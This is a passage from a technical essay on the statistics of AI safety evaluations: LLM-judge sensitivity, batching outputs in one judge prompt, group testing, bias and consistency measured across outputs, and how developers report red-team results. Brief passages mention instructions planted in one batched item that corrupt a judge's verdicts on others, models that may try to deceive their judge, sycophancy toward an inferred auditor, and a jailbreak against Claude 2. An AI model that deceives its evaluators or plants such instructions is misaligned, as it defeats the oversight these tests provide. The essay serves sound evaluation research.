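which is zero or negative for any judge better than chance. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a gate that reports no failures leaves the true rate completely unknown unless people also check the outputs.

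That conclusion holds for this gate but not in general, because knowing a gate's sensitivity can put an upper limit on the failure rate. If 100 independent conversations produce no flags, the flagged rate is at most about 3% with 95% confidence. If the gate is known to catch at least 20% of failing conversations, the failure rate is then at most about 15%. As the sensitivity falls towards 3%, this limit rises to 100%. This gate had practically no sensitivity to the failures that people found, so the absence of flags was compatible with any rate of those failures.

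The one-in-five figure can't supply the missing information, because it is a share of failure patterns, and a pattern can occur in many conversations. Zhang and colleagues use it to illustrate how a flagged rate of 10% could correspond to a true rate between 29% and 56%, but they warn that the calculation mixes two units and assumes a specificity they never measured. The test conversations also contained more of the difficult situations than ordinary orders would.

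Human reviewers, whose judgments are the standard for all these corrections, also miss failures. In the sample of 80 conversations, one reader found failures in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common. In seven of the eight conversations they disagreed on, one reader had overlooked a real failure.

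## Grading many outputs in one prompt

The corrections for a judge's errors assume that its verdict on one output doesn't depend on the other outputs. Testers who use a language model as the judge may break this assumption by putting many outputs into one prompt to save money. Every request repeats the judge's instructions, so a tester who puts 25 outputs into one prompt pays for the instructions once instead of 25 times.

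She can then ask the judge for a separate verdict on each output or for a single verdict on whether any of them is a failure. The main risk with separate verdicts is that the other outputs in the prompt affect the verdict on each one. If she asks for a single verdict, the main risk is that the judge overlooks one failure among many safe outputs.

### Verdicts that depend on their neighbours

In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) call verdicts separable if each verdict depends only on the item being judged, not on the other items in the prompt or the item's position among them. The design of an ordinary language model doesn't ensure this. When the model writes its verdict on the twelfth of 25 items, it has already read the other 24 and written eleven verdicts, all of which can affect the twelfth verdict.

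In one example, the model Qwen3-4B graded a student's answer to a science question as correct when it read the answer alone. It graded the same answer as partially correct in two random batches and as correct in a third, each time with high confidence.

Xie and Alanwar used 2,000 items for each of three tasks: rating the harm in social-media comments, grading short science answers, and predicting a reviewer's star rating from the review's text. They turned each rating into a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a comment was at least as harmful as a personal insult. Each model graded every item alone and in batches of 25, using three random divisions of the items into batches. They always used the model's most likely next token, so random sampling couldn't cause differences between an item's grades.

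Even trivial changes to a prompt alter some decisions. To measure this, the researchers kept the batches the same but renamed the items' labels, reworded the instruction, or ran the prompts one at a time. The last of these tests measures the numerical noise from processing several prompts together. The table compares the largest of these effects with the effect of a new random batch.

| Tasks | Models | Decisions changed by a new batch | Decisions changed by the largest trivial change |
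|---|---|---|---|
| Harm and science answers | Five with 4–9 billion parameters | 11–22% | 4.2–8.4% |
| Harm and science answers | Four with 14–32 billion parameters | 6–15% | 1.8–5.5% |
| Star ratings | Five with 4–9 billion parameters | 2.9–3.9% | 1.3–2.2% |

The effect was small for star ratings, which are easy to predict. On the other two tasks, the five smaller models changed 6–21% of their decisions even on items they had graded with high confidence when each was graded alone. Smaller batches helped only partly. Even with five items per prompt, 9–16% of decisions differed from those on single items.

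These changes hardly affected AUROC, a common measure of a judge's quality. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful comment gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. For the five smaller models on harm and science answers, batching changed AUROC by between −0.033 and +0.010. For the four larger models, AUROC on harm rose.

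AUROC depends only on how a judge ranks comments, so it doesn't measure whether the judge has become stricter or more lenient overall. The smaller Gemma-4 model flagged 49% of comments when it graded them one at a time and 31% when it graded them in batches, while its AUROC rose slightly, from 0.827 to 0.835. A tester who measured this judge's sensitivity and specificity on single comments would apply the wrong correction to its batched verdicts.

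### How changes cancel in a total

In an invented example, a judge grades 1,000 outputs twice, in different random batches.

| | Flagged in the second grading | Cleared in the second grading |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged in the first grading | 40 | 60 |
| Cleared in the first grading | 60 | 840 |

Both gradings flag 10% of the outputs, although 120 verdicts changed. 60 outputs are flagged only in the first grading, and another 60 only in the second. If half of the outputs in each of these groups are real failures, the two gradings also have the same accuracy, sensitivity and specificity. But if the tester removes the flagged outputs, the choice of batches determines which 30 of these 60 failures stay in the set.

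In general, if $e_A$ and $e_B$ are the shares of wrong verdicts in two gradings and $e_{AB}$ is the share of outputs that both get wrong, then

$$\text{share of verdicts that differ} = e_A + e_B - 2e_{AB}$$

Two gradings that are each 80% accurate can therefore differ on anything from none of the outputs to 40% of them.

Xie and Alanwar also explain why a slight influence on a judge's scores can change many verdicts. In their model, the judge gives each item a hidden score and flags it if the score exceeds a threshold. The scores follow a bell curve, and the batch accounts for a share $D$ of their variance. If half of all items lie above the threshold, then

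$$\text{share of verdicts that differ between two random batches} = \frac{\arccos(1-D)}{\pi}$$

A $D$ of 1% changes 4.5% of verdicts, and a $D$ of 10% changes 14.4%. For small $D$, the share of changed verdicts grows with the square root of $D$, while the loss in AUROC grows in proportion to $D$. On harm and science answers, the estimated $D$ was 6–24% for the five smaller models.

Failures in a safety test are usually much rarer than in this calculation. If the judge flags only 1% of outputs and $D$ is 10%, then under the same model, two random batches would disagree on 0.9% of outputs. In a set of 10,000 outputs with 100 flags, a second grading would clear about 46 of the flagged outputs and flag about 46 others. This is an extrapolation, since the judges in the experiments usually answered yes for between a third and two thirds of the items.

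### Order, position and neighbours

To find out what changes a verdict, Xie and Alanwar compared each random batch with altered versions of it. They reordered an item's neighbours but left the item in place, reordered the whole batch, or left the item in place and gave it new neighbours, which also changed the order. From the differences between these versions, they estimated how much each feature contributes. On harm and science answers, the order of the neighbours accounted for 42–69% of the difference in hidden scores between two random batches, and the item's own position for 9–32%. The choice of neighbours accounted for 11–22%, according to a later and more precise experiment. (Before the first runs, they had chosen a measure that put the neighbours' share at 22–44%, but they found that it gave too much weight to the first position in the batch.)

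Verdicts on the first item, which the model writes before any others, were the most stable. When the researchers kept an item in place and reordered 20 of its 24 neighbours, 4% of verdicts changed for items in the first position, compared with 10–12% in the other positions they tested.

Another experiment stopped the model just before it wrote a verdict and edited the preceding text. Replacing only the model's earlier verdicts with those from another batch changed 7–23% of decisions, and replacing only the other texts in the batch changed 9–26%. So a judge that saw the other texts but not its own earlier verdicts would probably still not be separable.

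Majority voting reduces the disagreement between two random batches slowly. After the judge graded each batch in nine different orders, 52–60% of the disagreement remained. Reordering averages out the effects of order and position, but each output is still graded alongside the same others. If batching cuts costs by 80%, grading in nine orders also costs 1.8 times as much as grading every output alone.

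Taking a majority vote over different batches also averages out the effect of the other items in each batch, but it doesn't restore the verdicts given when each item is graded alone. One random batch disagreed with those single-item verdicts on 10.9–19.8% of items, and the majority of fifteen random batches still disagreed on 8.4–17.8%, so batching shifts some verdicts systematically. The single-item verdict isn't always better, though, because in four of the ten combinations of model and task, the majority vote matched the human label on more than half of the items where it differed from the single-item verdict.

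Grading outputs together can also allow deliberate interference. Xie and Alanwar cite work by Yue and Yao in which instructions planted in one item corrupted the answers to others. Testers therefore have another reason to grade each output in a separate prompt when the model might try to deceive its judge.

### Accuracy and cost

In *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026) recommend batches of 25 to 100 items per prompt for most current models. They used eight commercial models to classify 3,962 tweets that people had already labelled, for example by topic, with 1 to 1,000 tweets per prompt. Up to 100 tweets per prompt, six models stayed within two percentage points of their single-tweet accuracy, while the cost fell by more than 80%. At 250 or more, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano fell by 27–36 points.

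*Navigating the Prompt Space* (2026) likewise found that for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, one text per prompt wasn't the most accurate choice in more than half of the configurations it tested.

These results are compatible with those of Xie and Alanwar, because accuracy can stay the same when some verdicts become correct and others become wrong. Pipal and colleagues put the tweets in one fixed random order and ran each condition once, so they didn't measure how many verdicts would change if the tweets were batched differently. Their raw results are public, so anyone could count the verdicts that changed between single prompts and batches.

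They defend the loss of accuracy on the grounds that it is smaller than the disagreement between the human coders, who differed on 6–21% of labels. But the loss of accuracy is a net change, while the coders' figure counts individual disagreements. The comparable figure for batching is the share of verdicts that changed, which was 11–22% on other texts and with smaller models, about as large as the disagreement between the coders.

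Grading several outputs in one prompt can change their grades. As with a judge's other errors, changes that cancel out do less harm to an estimated rate than to decisions about single outputs. Even for a rate, a researcher should check the judge's total against the labels for a sample graded in the same kind of batches.

The saving is also smaller if the provider offers caching, where it stores the model's processing of a repeated opening text and charges less to reuse it. Xie and Alanwar give formulas for the cost. In the next table, the instructions have 1,000 tokens, each output has 200, and cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price. The figures leave out the judge's answers and the one-time cost of storing the instructions.

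| Method | Cost per output, in full-price input tokens |
|---|---|
| One output per prompt | 1,200 |
| One output per prompt, cached instructions | 300 |
| 25 outputs per prompt | 240 |
| 25 outputs per prompt, cached instructions | 204 |

Caching alone saves 94% as much as batching without caching, and each output still has its own prompt. Caching works only if all the instructions come before the output. Some providers cache only texts above a minimum length, which ranges from 512 to 4,096 tokens depending on the model.

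### Batches of studies and batches of criteria

*Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews* (Hida, Ribeiro and Hida, 2026) compares single prompts with batches of 20 on a different task. The models decided from titles and abstracts which studies were relevant to a systematic review, a review that tries to cover all the research on a question. Across five reviews, batching changed 5.6–26.7% of the decisions by the open-weight model Llama-3.3-70B and 1.3–14.0% of those by GPT-5-mini.

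One of these reviews had 71 relevant studies among 2,048. Batching raised Llama's F2 score, which penalises a missed study more than a needless inclusion, from 0.37 to 0.46. But of the 114 decisions that changed, 29 became correct and 85 became wrong. Llama newly included 101 studies, of which 29 were relevant, and newly excluded 13, which the figures imply were all relevant. Overall it found 16 more relevant studies, so the higher score is justified, but the score doesn't show that Llama also missed 13 relevant studies it had found without batching.

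Hida and colleagues ran each condition once, so random variation between runs may have caused some of the changes. This variation was probably small for Llama, because adding a sentence about the expected share of relevant studies to the batched prompts changed none of its 6,642 decisions.

With batching, Llama included more studies in reviews where at most 17% were relevant, and far fewer in the one review where 53% were. GPT-5-mini's inclusions didn't change in a consistent direction in the reviews with few relevant studies. Hida and colleagues suggest that Llama may tend to include an intermediate share of each batch, though they can't establish the cause from their experiment. If a safety judge did the same, it would raise many false alarms in batches where failures are rare.

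A prompt can also combine several questions about one output. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had judges check answers to medical and scientific questions against lists of criteria, either one criterion per prompt or all at once. Combining the criteria reduced accuracy in seven of eight settings, and reduced agreement between repeated gradings in seven of eight. The correct labels came from a majority vote of three stronger models rather than from people. The smaller judge, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, marked more criteria as met when they were combined, especially those early or in the middle of the list. The judgments of the larger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, changed much less.

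Pipal and colleagues found a smaller effect when they asked several questions about each tweet. With up to ten questions, seven of their eight models stayed within 2.2 points of their accuracy on one question. With 25 questions, seven of the eight lost between 1.6 and 6.1 points. Padding the prompt to the same length with background text did not lower accuracy by a comparable amount, so the number of questions mattered more than the length.

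None of this evidence on changed verdicts comes from the strongest current models. Xie and Alanwar's main results are for open-weight models with at most 32 billion parameters. They also report an earlier study of a closed moderation model, in which batches of 16 changed 9.2% and 10.7% of decisions on two collections of Chinese comments, compared with 1.7% and 1.5% when they repeated the same batches. Larger models were often, but not always, more stable. When the models judged harm, a new batch changed 14.6% of decisions by Qwen3-32B and 15.5% by Qwen3-8B. A tester with a stronger judge can measure the effect without labels by grading the same outputs twice in different random batches and counting the verdicts that differ.

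### One verdict for a whole group

Asking for a single verdict on several outputs resembles a method that dates from the Second World War, when its first purpose was to test soldiers for syphilis. In what statisticians call Dorfman testing, a laboratory mixes samples from several people and tests the mixture. If the result is negative, it clears everyone in the group. If it is positive, it tests each person separately. With a share $p$ of positive samples, independent of each other, and groups of $g$ people, the expected number of tests per person is

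$$\frac{1}{g} + 1-(1-p)^g$$

The first term is each person's share of the group test, and the rest is the chance that the group needs individual tests. At a rate of 1%, groups of ten need 0.1 + 0.096, or about 0.2 tests per person. At 0.1%, groups of 32 need 0.06 tests per person. At 10%, the best group size is four, which needs 0.59, and above about 31% no group size reduces the number of tests. *Efficient Neural Network based Classification and Outlier Detection for Image Moderation* (Ghosh, Saxena and Rajwade, 2023) also gives a worst-case limit of $2\sqrt{nk}$ tests when $k$ of $n$ items are positive and the groups have size $\sqrt{n/k}$. For ten failures among 1,000 outputs, the limit is 200 tests.

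Most of this advantage disappears when the judge is a language model. A laboratory runs one test on a mixed sample, but the model has to read all ten outputs. With the token counts from the cost example and no caching, groups of ten use about 415 tokens per output, a third as many as single prompts instead of a fifth. Asking for ten separate verdicts in the same prompts would use 300 tokens per output, because the judge wouldn't have to reread the outputs in flagged groups.

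The calculation also assumes the group test never misses a positive sample. Suppose a judge catches 90% of failures when it reads them alone, but 60% when it reads one failure among nine safe outputs. The judge has to catch a failure in both rounds, so if its misses are independent, it finds 54% of failures. The next table applies these rates to 1,000 outputs with ten failures, each in a different group, and assumes no false alarms.

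| | Single outputs | Groups of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Failures missed, on average | 1 | 4.6 |
| Chance of finding all ten | 35% | 0.2% |
| Estimated failure rate, corrected for a sensitivity of 90% | 1% | 0.6% |

The loss is serious for a universal claim, because clearing a group clears every output in it. The estimated rate is wrong because the tester measured the judge's sensitivity on single outputs. To correct the rate, she would need the sensitivity of the whole procedure.

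### Evidence from image classifiers

In *Neural Group Testing to Accelerate Deep Learning*, Liang and Zou (2020) tested giving one verdict for a group of images. They trained a neural network to detect firearms in a set of 48,800 images, about one in 1,000 of which showed one. The network found every image with a firearm when it checked images one at a time. They then combined several images into one input, retrained the network to decide whether the group contained a firearm, and checked each image in flagged groups again.

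The result depended on how the images were combined. Averaging the pixels found 92% of the firearms with groups of two and 64% with groups of four, where each image contributes only a quarter of its strength to the average. A better design processed each image separately through the first fifth of the network's layers, then kept only the highest value of each feature across the group, so a strong sign of a firearm in one image could still be detected whatever the other images showed. This version found all the firearms with groups of up to 16.

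The most efficient design merged the images in several stages, retested flagged groups in smaller groups, and used 26% of the computation needed to test each image separately. All the designs also raised fewer false alarms than separate testing, because an image had to fail more than one check to be flagged. But the test set contained only about 50 firearms, so even a design that found all of them could have a miss rate of up to about 6%.

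Ghosh and colleagues address the problem of groups that wrongly test negative. They put each image in several groups, and their network estimates how many objectionable images each group contains. An algorithm then finds the set of objectionable images that best fits all the counts, so it can still identify an objectionable image when one count is wrong.

Both methods change the network, whereas a tester who puts ten outputs into one prompt relies on a model that nobody has trained to grade this way. Liang and Zou left text to future work. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) comes closer, because its models have to list the harmful sentences in a long text by number. This task still has a separate answer for each sentence, so it doesn't directly measure how well a model gives one verdict on a group. Xie and Alanwar also cite a study in which GPT-4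 labelled violent speech less often in larger batches, which suggests that a judge can miss more failures as the text grows.

A tester can measure how often her judge misses failures in groups of outputs by hiding known failures at random positions among safe outputs. If the judge flags all 59 groups in a test, each with one hidden failure, she can conclude with 95% confidence that it catches at least 95% of failures of that kind in groups of that size. The judge could still miss subtler failures more often.

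## Properties that appear only across outputs or groups

A judge that reads each output in a separate prompt avoids the errors that batching causes, but it can't detect a property that no single output has. Suppose a model declines to write a joke about one nationality and writes a mild joke about another. Each response is acceptable alone, and only comparing them reveals a problem. Individually harmless outputs can also cause harm when combined.

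### Unequal treatment of matched requests

In a paired-request test, the tester sends a model two requests that differ in one detail, such as a patient's gender, and compares the results. Let $a$ be the number of pairs in which the model refuses only the first version, $b$ the number in which it refuses only the second, and $N$ the number of pairs. Then

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{a+b}{N} \qquad\qquad \text{gap} = \frac{a-b}{N}$$

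If 140 of 1,000 pairs differ, the flip rate is 14%. The gap in refusal rates is zero if the refusals in those 140 pairs are split equally between the two groups, and 14 percentage points if they all fall on one group.

Fairness tests must use requests that the model should answer. In the *Qistas* (2026) protocol, a reviewer reads each request with the group removed and keeps it only if a well-behaved model would answer it. *Poli-Bias* (2026) compares answers to pairs of legally equivalent scenarios about different countries. Two Qwen3.5 models rejected the scenario's premise for only one of the two countries in 22.3% and 14.2% of the main pairs, compared with at most 2.8% for the other models.

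A flip rate means little without a control, because models often change their answers after any edit. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they instead reworded one sentence without changing its meaning, the model changed 14.1%.

They then repeated an earlier study of medical advice, using 100 patient descriptions and two Llama models. They compared edits of gender and style with rewordings that changed a similar share of the text. Only five of 120 statistical tests showed a larger effect than rewording, and all five involved adding expressive language, such as exclamations, with the smaller model. Sending the same prompt repeatedly was not a sufficient control. Of 24 effects, 14 exceeded the random variation between responses, but 12 of those were no larger than the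 effect of rewording.

These results don't establish that the models treat patients equally. The medical test was small, and a rewording that accidentally changes the meaning can also change the answer, which makes a real effect of gender harder to detect. Flip rates can also miss a consistent bias. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B whether each of 4,472 biographies described a professor or a nurse. Swapping the gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than rewording did. But changing a biography from male to female multiplied the odds of "professor" by about 0.6. The model's probabilities were usually too close to 0 or 100% for this to change its answer, but a 50% probability of "professor" would have fallen to 38%.

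A model may also treat people differently depending on who is asking. According to *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), six models shifted their political answers towards the asker's stated politics, and all six shifted further for conservatives than for liberals. A tester who always asks in the same way would miss this.

### Sameness across answers

To measure how alike a set of answers is, researchers usually convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and near 0 if the texts are unrelated. For $n$ responses with embeddings $e_1$ to $e_n$, the average over all pairs is

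$$\bar{s} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i,e_j)$$

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. In 79% of the combinations of model and request, the average similarity between the model's responses exceeded 0.8. Responses from different models were also alike, with average similarities from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page.

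For scale, Jiang and colleagues report that randomly paired responses have a similarity between 0.1 and 0.2. Most of these pairs answer different requests, so they would differ regardless of how varied a model's ideas were. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter comparison with responses to the same request that express different ideas. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 in the original data, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61% of all pairs exceeded 0.8 even with a sampling method intended to increase variety. The models do repeat ideas, but much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same request.

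Neither study compares the models with people, who often call time a river too. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a few human responses online but discarded them because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

Counting ideas avoids some of the problems with embeddings. If a share $p_k$ of the responses expresses idea $k$, the effective number of ideas is

$$e^{H}, \qquad H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

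The effective number of ideas is 2 when two ideas are equally common and 1.4 when they are split 90% to 10%. For 750 new metaphors about time from 15 models, Schaeffer and colleagues found an effective number of 6.2 when they counted every comparison in every response, and 1.9 for the 617 responses that used a single metaphor. The river appeared in 85% of those 617 responses and the rest were scattered over many other metaphors, so a value near 2 does not always mean that two ideas were common. The share of the most common idea is therefore worth reporting as well.

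Whether it is a fault for a model to give everyone the same answer depends on the request. Everyone who asks for the maximum dose of a painkiller should get the same figure, but novelists who ask for a plot should get different ones.

### Contradictions between answers

If two answers make incompatible factual claims, at least one is false, and a judge can recognize this without knowing which one. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) drew 20 answers to each of 175 short questions. They chose questions with a clear meaning and either high stakes or an obviously desirable answer, so that a consistent model would have little reason to vary its answers. Claude Opus 4.8 read all 20 answers to a question together and sorted them into positions that no single speaker could sincerely hold at once.

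The effective number of positions, calculated with the same formula, averaged 1.06 for commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A model would have the same average if one answer in 20 differed on about 30% of the questions and all answers agreed on the rest. The number was 1.1 to 2.3 times as high for versions of GPT-4.1 further trained on narrow data, such as insecure computer code. The version trained on insecure code gave five incompatible descriptions of itself when asked who it was.

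Researchers use such models to study misaligned goals and usually report the share of misaligned responses. A model with a stable harmful goal could have the same share as one that changes its identity from answer to answer. The two least consistent models also lost 16 and 20 points on a mathematics test, so general damage from the training may explain part of their inconsistency.

Contradictions can also arise between answers to different questions. *CAPE* (2025) tests models on personality statements, including 73 pairs with opposite meanings, such as "You distrust people" and "You trust what people say". Models were consistent on statements with similar meanings but often failed to give opposite answers to opposite ones.

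Checking every pair of outputs may not be enough to find an inconsistency. *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks* (2025) defines a set of statements as inconsistent if any two or more of them conflict. Suppose a model tells one user that a clinic opens on exactly one day of the weekend, another that it is closed on Saturday, and a third that it is closed on Sunday. Any two of these answers can be true together, but all three can't. Checking larger groups takes many more comparisons, since a set of 1,000 answers contains about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three.

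### A one-sided mix of defensible answers

If 100 people ask for a short essay about nuclear power and 95 receive an argument in favour, the set of essays is one-sided even if each one is accurate and well argued. *IssueBench* (2025) defines issue bias as a consistent tendency to take one stance on an issue. It contains about 2.5 million prompts, made by combining 212 political issues, each worded in three ways, with 3,916 kinds of writing request taken from real conversations. A tester can label each response as for, neutral or against and calculate the share of each, but must still decide what the shares should be, since a consistent stance is desirable on some issues.

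Another approach is to ask for both sides and compare how well the model argues each. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of opposing requests on 150 topics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges each pair of responses by comparing their depth, engagement and evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score, even if the bullet points would be acceptable alone. Scores for even-handedness ranged from 66% for Llama 4 to 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

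These scores don't measure which party a model favours, so a model whose uneven pairs all favour one party can get the same score as a model that favours each party half the time. Anthropic also notes that every pair counts equally, however much its topic matters in public debate.

Graders can also disagree about pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of pairs, while human graders in a similar test agreed on 85%. The results differed most for Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair in which one response was helpful and neutral in tone but didn't do what the user had asked.

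OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) instead scores each response alone, from 0 for no bias to 1. A judge can detect one-sided coverage within a response this way, but not a one-sided mix of responses. But the test asks about each of its 100 topics from five political angles, so the researchers could compare groups of scores afterwards. They found that emotionally charged liberal questions led to more bias than charged conservative ones.

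### When a pooled rate reverses a comparison

OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. The total includes recipes and computer code. If one response in 1,000 were about politics, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean a rate of 10% among political responses.

Pooling can reverse which of two models has the lower failure rate. In this invented example, model A has the lower rate on both kinds of prompt but the higher rate overall.

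| | Easy prompts | Hard prompts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 of 100 (1%) | 180 of 900 (20%) | 181 of 1,000 (18.1%) |
| Model B | 18 of 900 (2%) | 25 of 100 (25%) | 43 of 1,000 (4.3%) |

Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025) gives the example of a drug that appears to help patients overall but harms them in every age group. The explanation is that a pooled rate weights each group's rate $r_g$ by the group's share $w_g$ of the prompts:

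$$r = \sum_g w_g\, r_g$$

Hard prompts make up 90% of A's test but only 10% of B's. If both models received B's mix, A would fail 2.9% of the time and B 4.3%. With A's mix, the rates would be 18.1% and 22.7%. A is safer whenever both models get the same mix.

Someone choosing a model for a stream of requests should therefore use each model's separate failure rates on hard and easy requests, weighted by the mix she expects. The pooled rates measure how often each model failed on the requests it actually handled. A company that keeps A on hard requests and B on easy ones needs the pooled rates to plan how many reviewers to hire.

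The pooled rates can also be the right comparison if a model influences the difficulty of its own prompts. Suppose both models start with similar users, but A's answers encourage users to ask more dangerous follow-up questions. The extra hard prompts are then part of A's effect, and comparing the models only within each level of difficulty would miss that part.

If the table came from a real test, the counts would be too small to show that A is safer on either kind of prompt. One failure in 100 is compatible with a true rate from 0.03% to 5.4%, and the five-point difference on hard prompts has a standard error of 4.5 points. But the pooled difference is far too large to be due to chance, so a significance test on the pooled rates would strongly support choosing the wrong model.

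Real evaluations show milder versions of this problem. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) tested whether training a model to be fairer about one attribute made it less fair about others. The pooled data showed no such harm, but separating the questions by context revealed significant harm in ambiguous contexts for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), which concerns capability, found that the ranking of 29.5% of model pairs reversed between science questions and questions about art and sports.

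An average can also improve while the differences between groups grow. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports that standard training methods raised the overall quality of responses but widened the differences in quality between demographic groups.

One remedy is to report the result for the worst group. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) measures a model's accuracy separately on questions whose answer is yes and questions whose answer is no, then takes the lower of the two. A model that always answers yes scores 0% on this measure, but 50% on the average of the two accuracies.

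Another measure is the spread, the difference between the best and worst groups. *Polistemics* (2026), a test of how models present information about political parties, found average spreads of 4.7, 8.3 and 11.9 points for three models. Both measures look worse as the number of groups grows or the groups get smaller, even if a model treats every group alike. One German party in *Polistemics* had results for only 17 of 38 statements, so its score was less certain than the others. A tester should therefore choose the groups in advance and report the number of outputs in each.

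### What an average severity hides

Averages cause another problem when the judge gives severity scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts. Suppose the scale runs from 0 for harmless to 1 for the gravest harm. The table lists the failures in three hypothetical sets of 1,000 outputs each, and all other outputs score 0.

| Measure | 100 failures at 0.01 | One failure at 1 | Two failures at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
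| Mean | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Number at 0.5 or above | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Mean of the worst 10% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Mean of the worst 1% | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Maximum | 0.01 | 1 | 0.5 |

If working instructions for a weapon score 100 times as high as a rude word, 100 rude words raise the mean as much as one set of instructions. This is reasonable only if harms add up and scores are proportional to harm, as they would be if each score were the cost of a refund. The mean has no clear meaning on the many severity scales that only rank outputs, where a 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad.

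Using a threshold requires only a ranking of the outputs by severity. It separates the trivial failures from the others, but it doesn't measure how far each output is above or below the threshold, so the two moderate failures together look worse than the single grave one.

The mean of the worst tail depends on the tail's size. Over the worst 10% of outputs, the three sets again have equal means. Over the worst 1%, the set with trivial failures differs from the other two, but one grave failure still counts as much as two moderate ones.

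The full distribution, for example the number of outputs in each band of severity, keeps all this information. One set is clearly safer than another if, at every level of severity, it has no more outputs at or above that level, and at some level it has fewer. No two sets in the table can be ranked in this way, so someone has to decide how many lesser failures are as bad as one grave failure. Ranking the sets by mean severity also relies on such a decision, but it is implicit in the severity scale.

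OpenAI's evaluation, for example, gives the model o3 a bias score of 0.138. If this is an average over responses, it could come from mild bias in nearly every response or from severe bias in about one in seven. Even the reference responses that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity don't score zero, so many tiny penalties probably contribute. OpenAI also publishes separate results for each type of bias and each kind of prompt, which narrows the possibilities.

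### Treating the set as one long item

A critic could argue that set-level properties need no special treatment, because a tester can paste the outputs together and have a judge assess them as a single output. A contradiction between two answers then becomes a contradiction within one text. Anthropic does this with pairs of responses and Graham and colleagues do it with sets of 20, so the approach works for small sets.

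Judging several answers together makes the judge's task harder. Graham and colleagues had to balance the number of answers against the cost and the amount of text their judge could read. The order of the answers can affect a judge, so they repeated every judgment three times in different orders. They also tested the judge on artificial sets with known contradictions and compared it with a smaller model. The results were stable, but these checks add to the cost.

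Judging outputs in sets also leaves the tester with fewer verdicts. If she divides 1,000 outputs into 50 sets of 20 and the judge finds no problem, the 95% upper bound on the share of bad sets is about 6%. If the judge instead checked each output separately and found no problem, the bound on the share of bad outputs would be 0.3%. The sets may also separate outputs that need to be compared. If two of the 1,000 answers contradict each other and the tester forms the sets at random, the chance that both land in the same set is 1.9%.

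Testing whether a model treats groups unequally requires many responses to each version of a request, because the claim compares two probabilities. A single pair of responses isn't enough, even if it is judged perfectly. Suppose a model refuses 30% of the time, whichever group the request mentions. It treats the groups equally, but in 42% of pairs it will, by chance, refuse one version and answer the other.

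An evaluator can often avoid putting many outputs into one long item by labeling each output separately and then comparing the labels. A program can compare labels for refusals, stances and severity scores, using about the same resources as an ordinary test. But the evaluator has to know in advance which feature to record, and few people would think to record, for example, a clinic's opening days.

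## How developers, benchmarks and monitors state their results

Most readers of a safety evaluation see only a percentage or a sentence written by the developer or tester, not the verdicts on single outputs. To interpret it, they have to know what the tester counted, in which set of outputs, which judge gave the verdicts and how uncertain the result is.

### Four prompts out of 328

Anthropic tested Claude 2 on 328 prompts and reported four cases in which the judge rated a response as more harmful than a fixed refusal. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* points out that, according to the same passage of the model card, Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt. The four cases are therefore a count of prompts, although the judge scored 1,640 responses.

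The failure rate per prompt is 1.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. The rate per response can't be calculated exactly, because the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. If a prompt counted as a failure when at least one of its five responses was harmful, there were between 4 and 20 harmful responses, or 0.24% to 1.2% of all responses. According to the card, the jailbreak worked on about half the responses to one of the four prompts, so failures were probably concentrated on a few prompts.

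Kaur argues that claims about deployment should be based on the missing per-response rate, since users receive responses and not prompts. The published figure is closer to an at-least-one rate over five attempts, which is more relevant to people who retry.

### What a full report would contain

Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures, including Claude 2's card, and found only one result reported with exact counts of both failures and trials. Kaur calls the review preliminary, and nine documents are too few to estimate how often such disclosures omit these counts.

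Kaur also proposes a template with 22 fields for developers to complete for each category of harm before they use a clean result as evidence of safety. The basic fields are the unit, the number of trials, the number of failures, the number of responses per prompt and an upper bound on the failure rate. Others cover the correlation between related prompts, the smallest difference the test could detect, and the success rate of the attack against models known to be unsafe and models known to be acceptable. In the last group, developers record how closely the test prompts resemble those in use, and whether failures may be too rare for any practical test to find.

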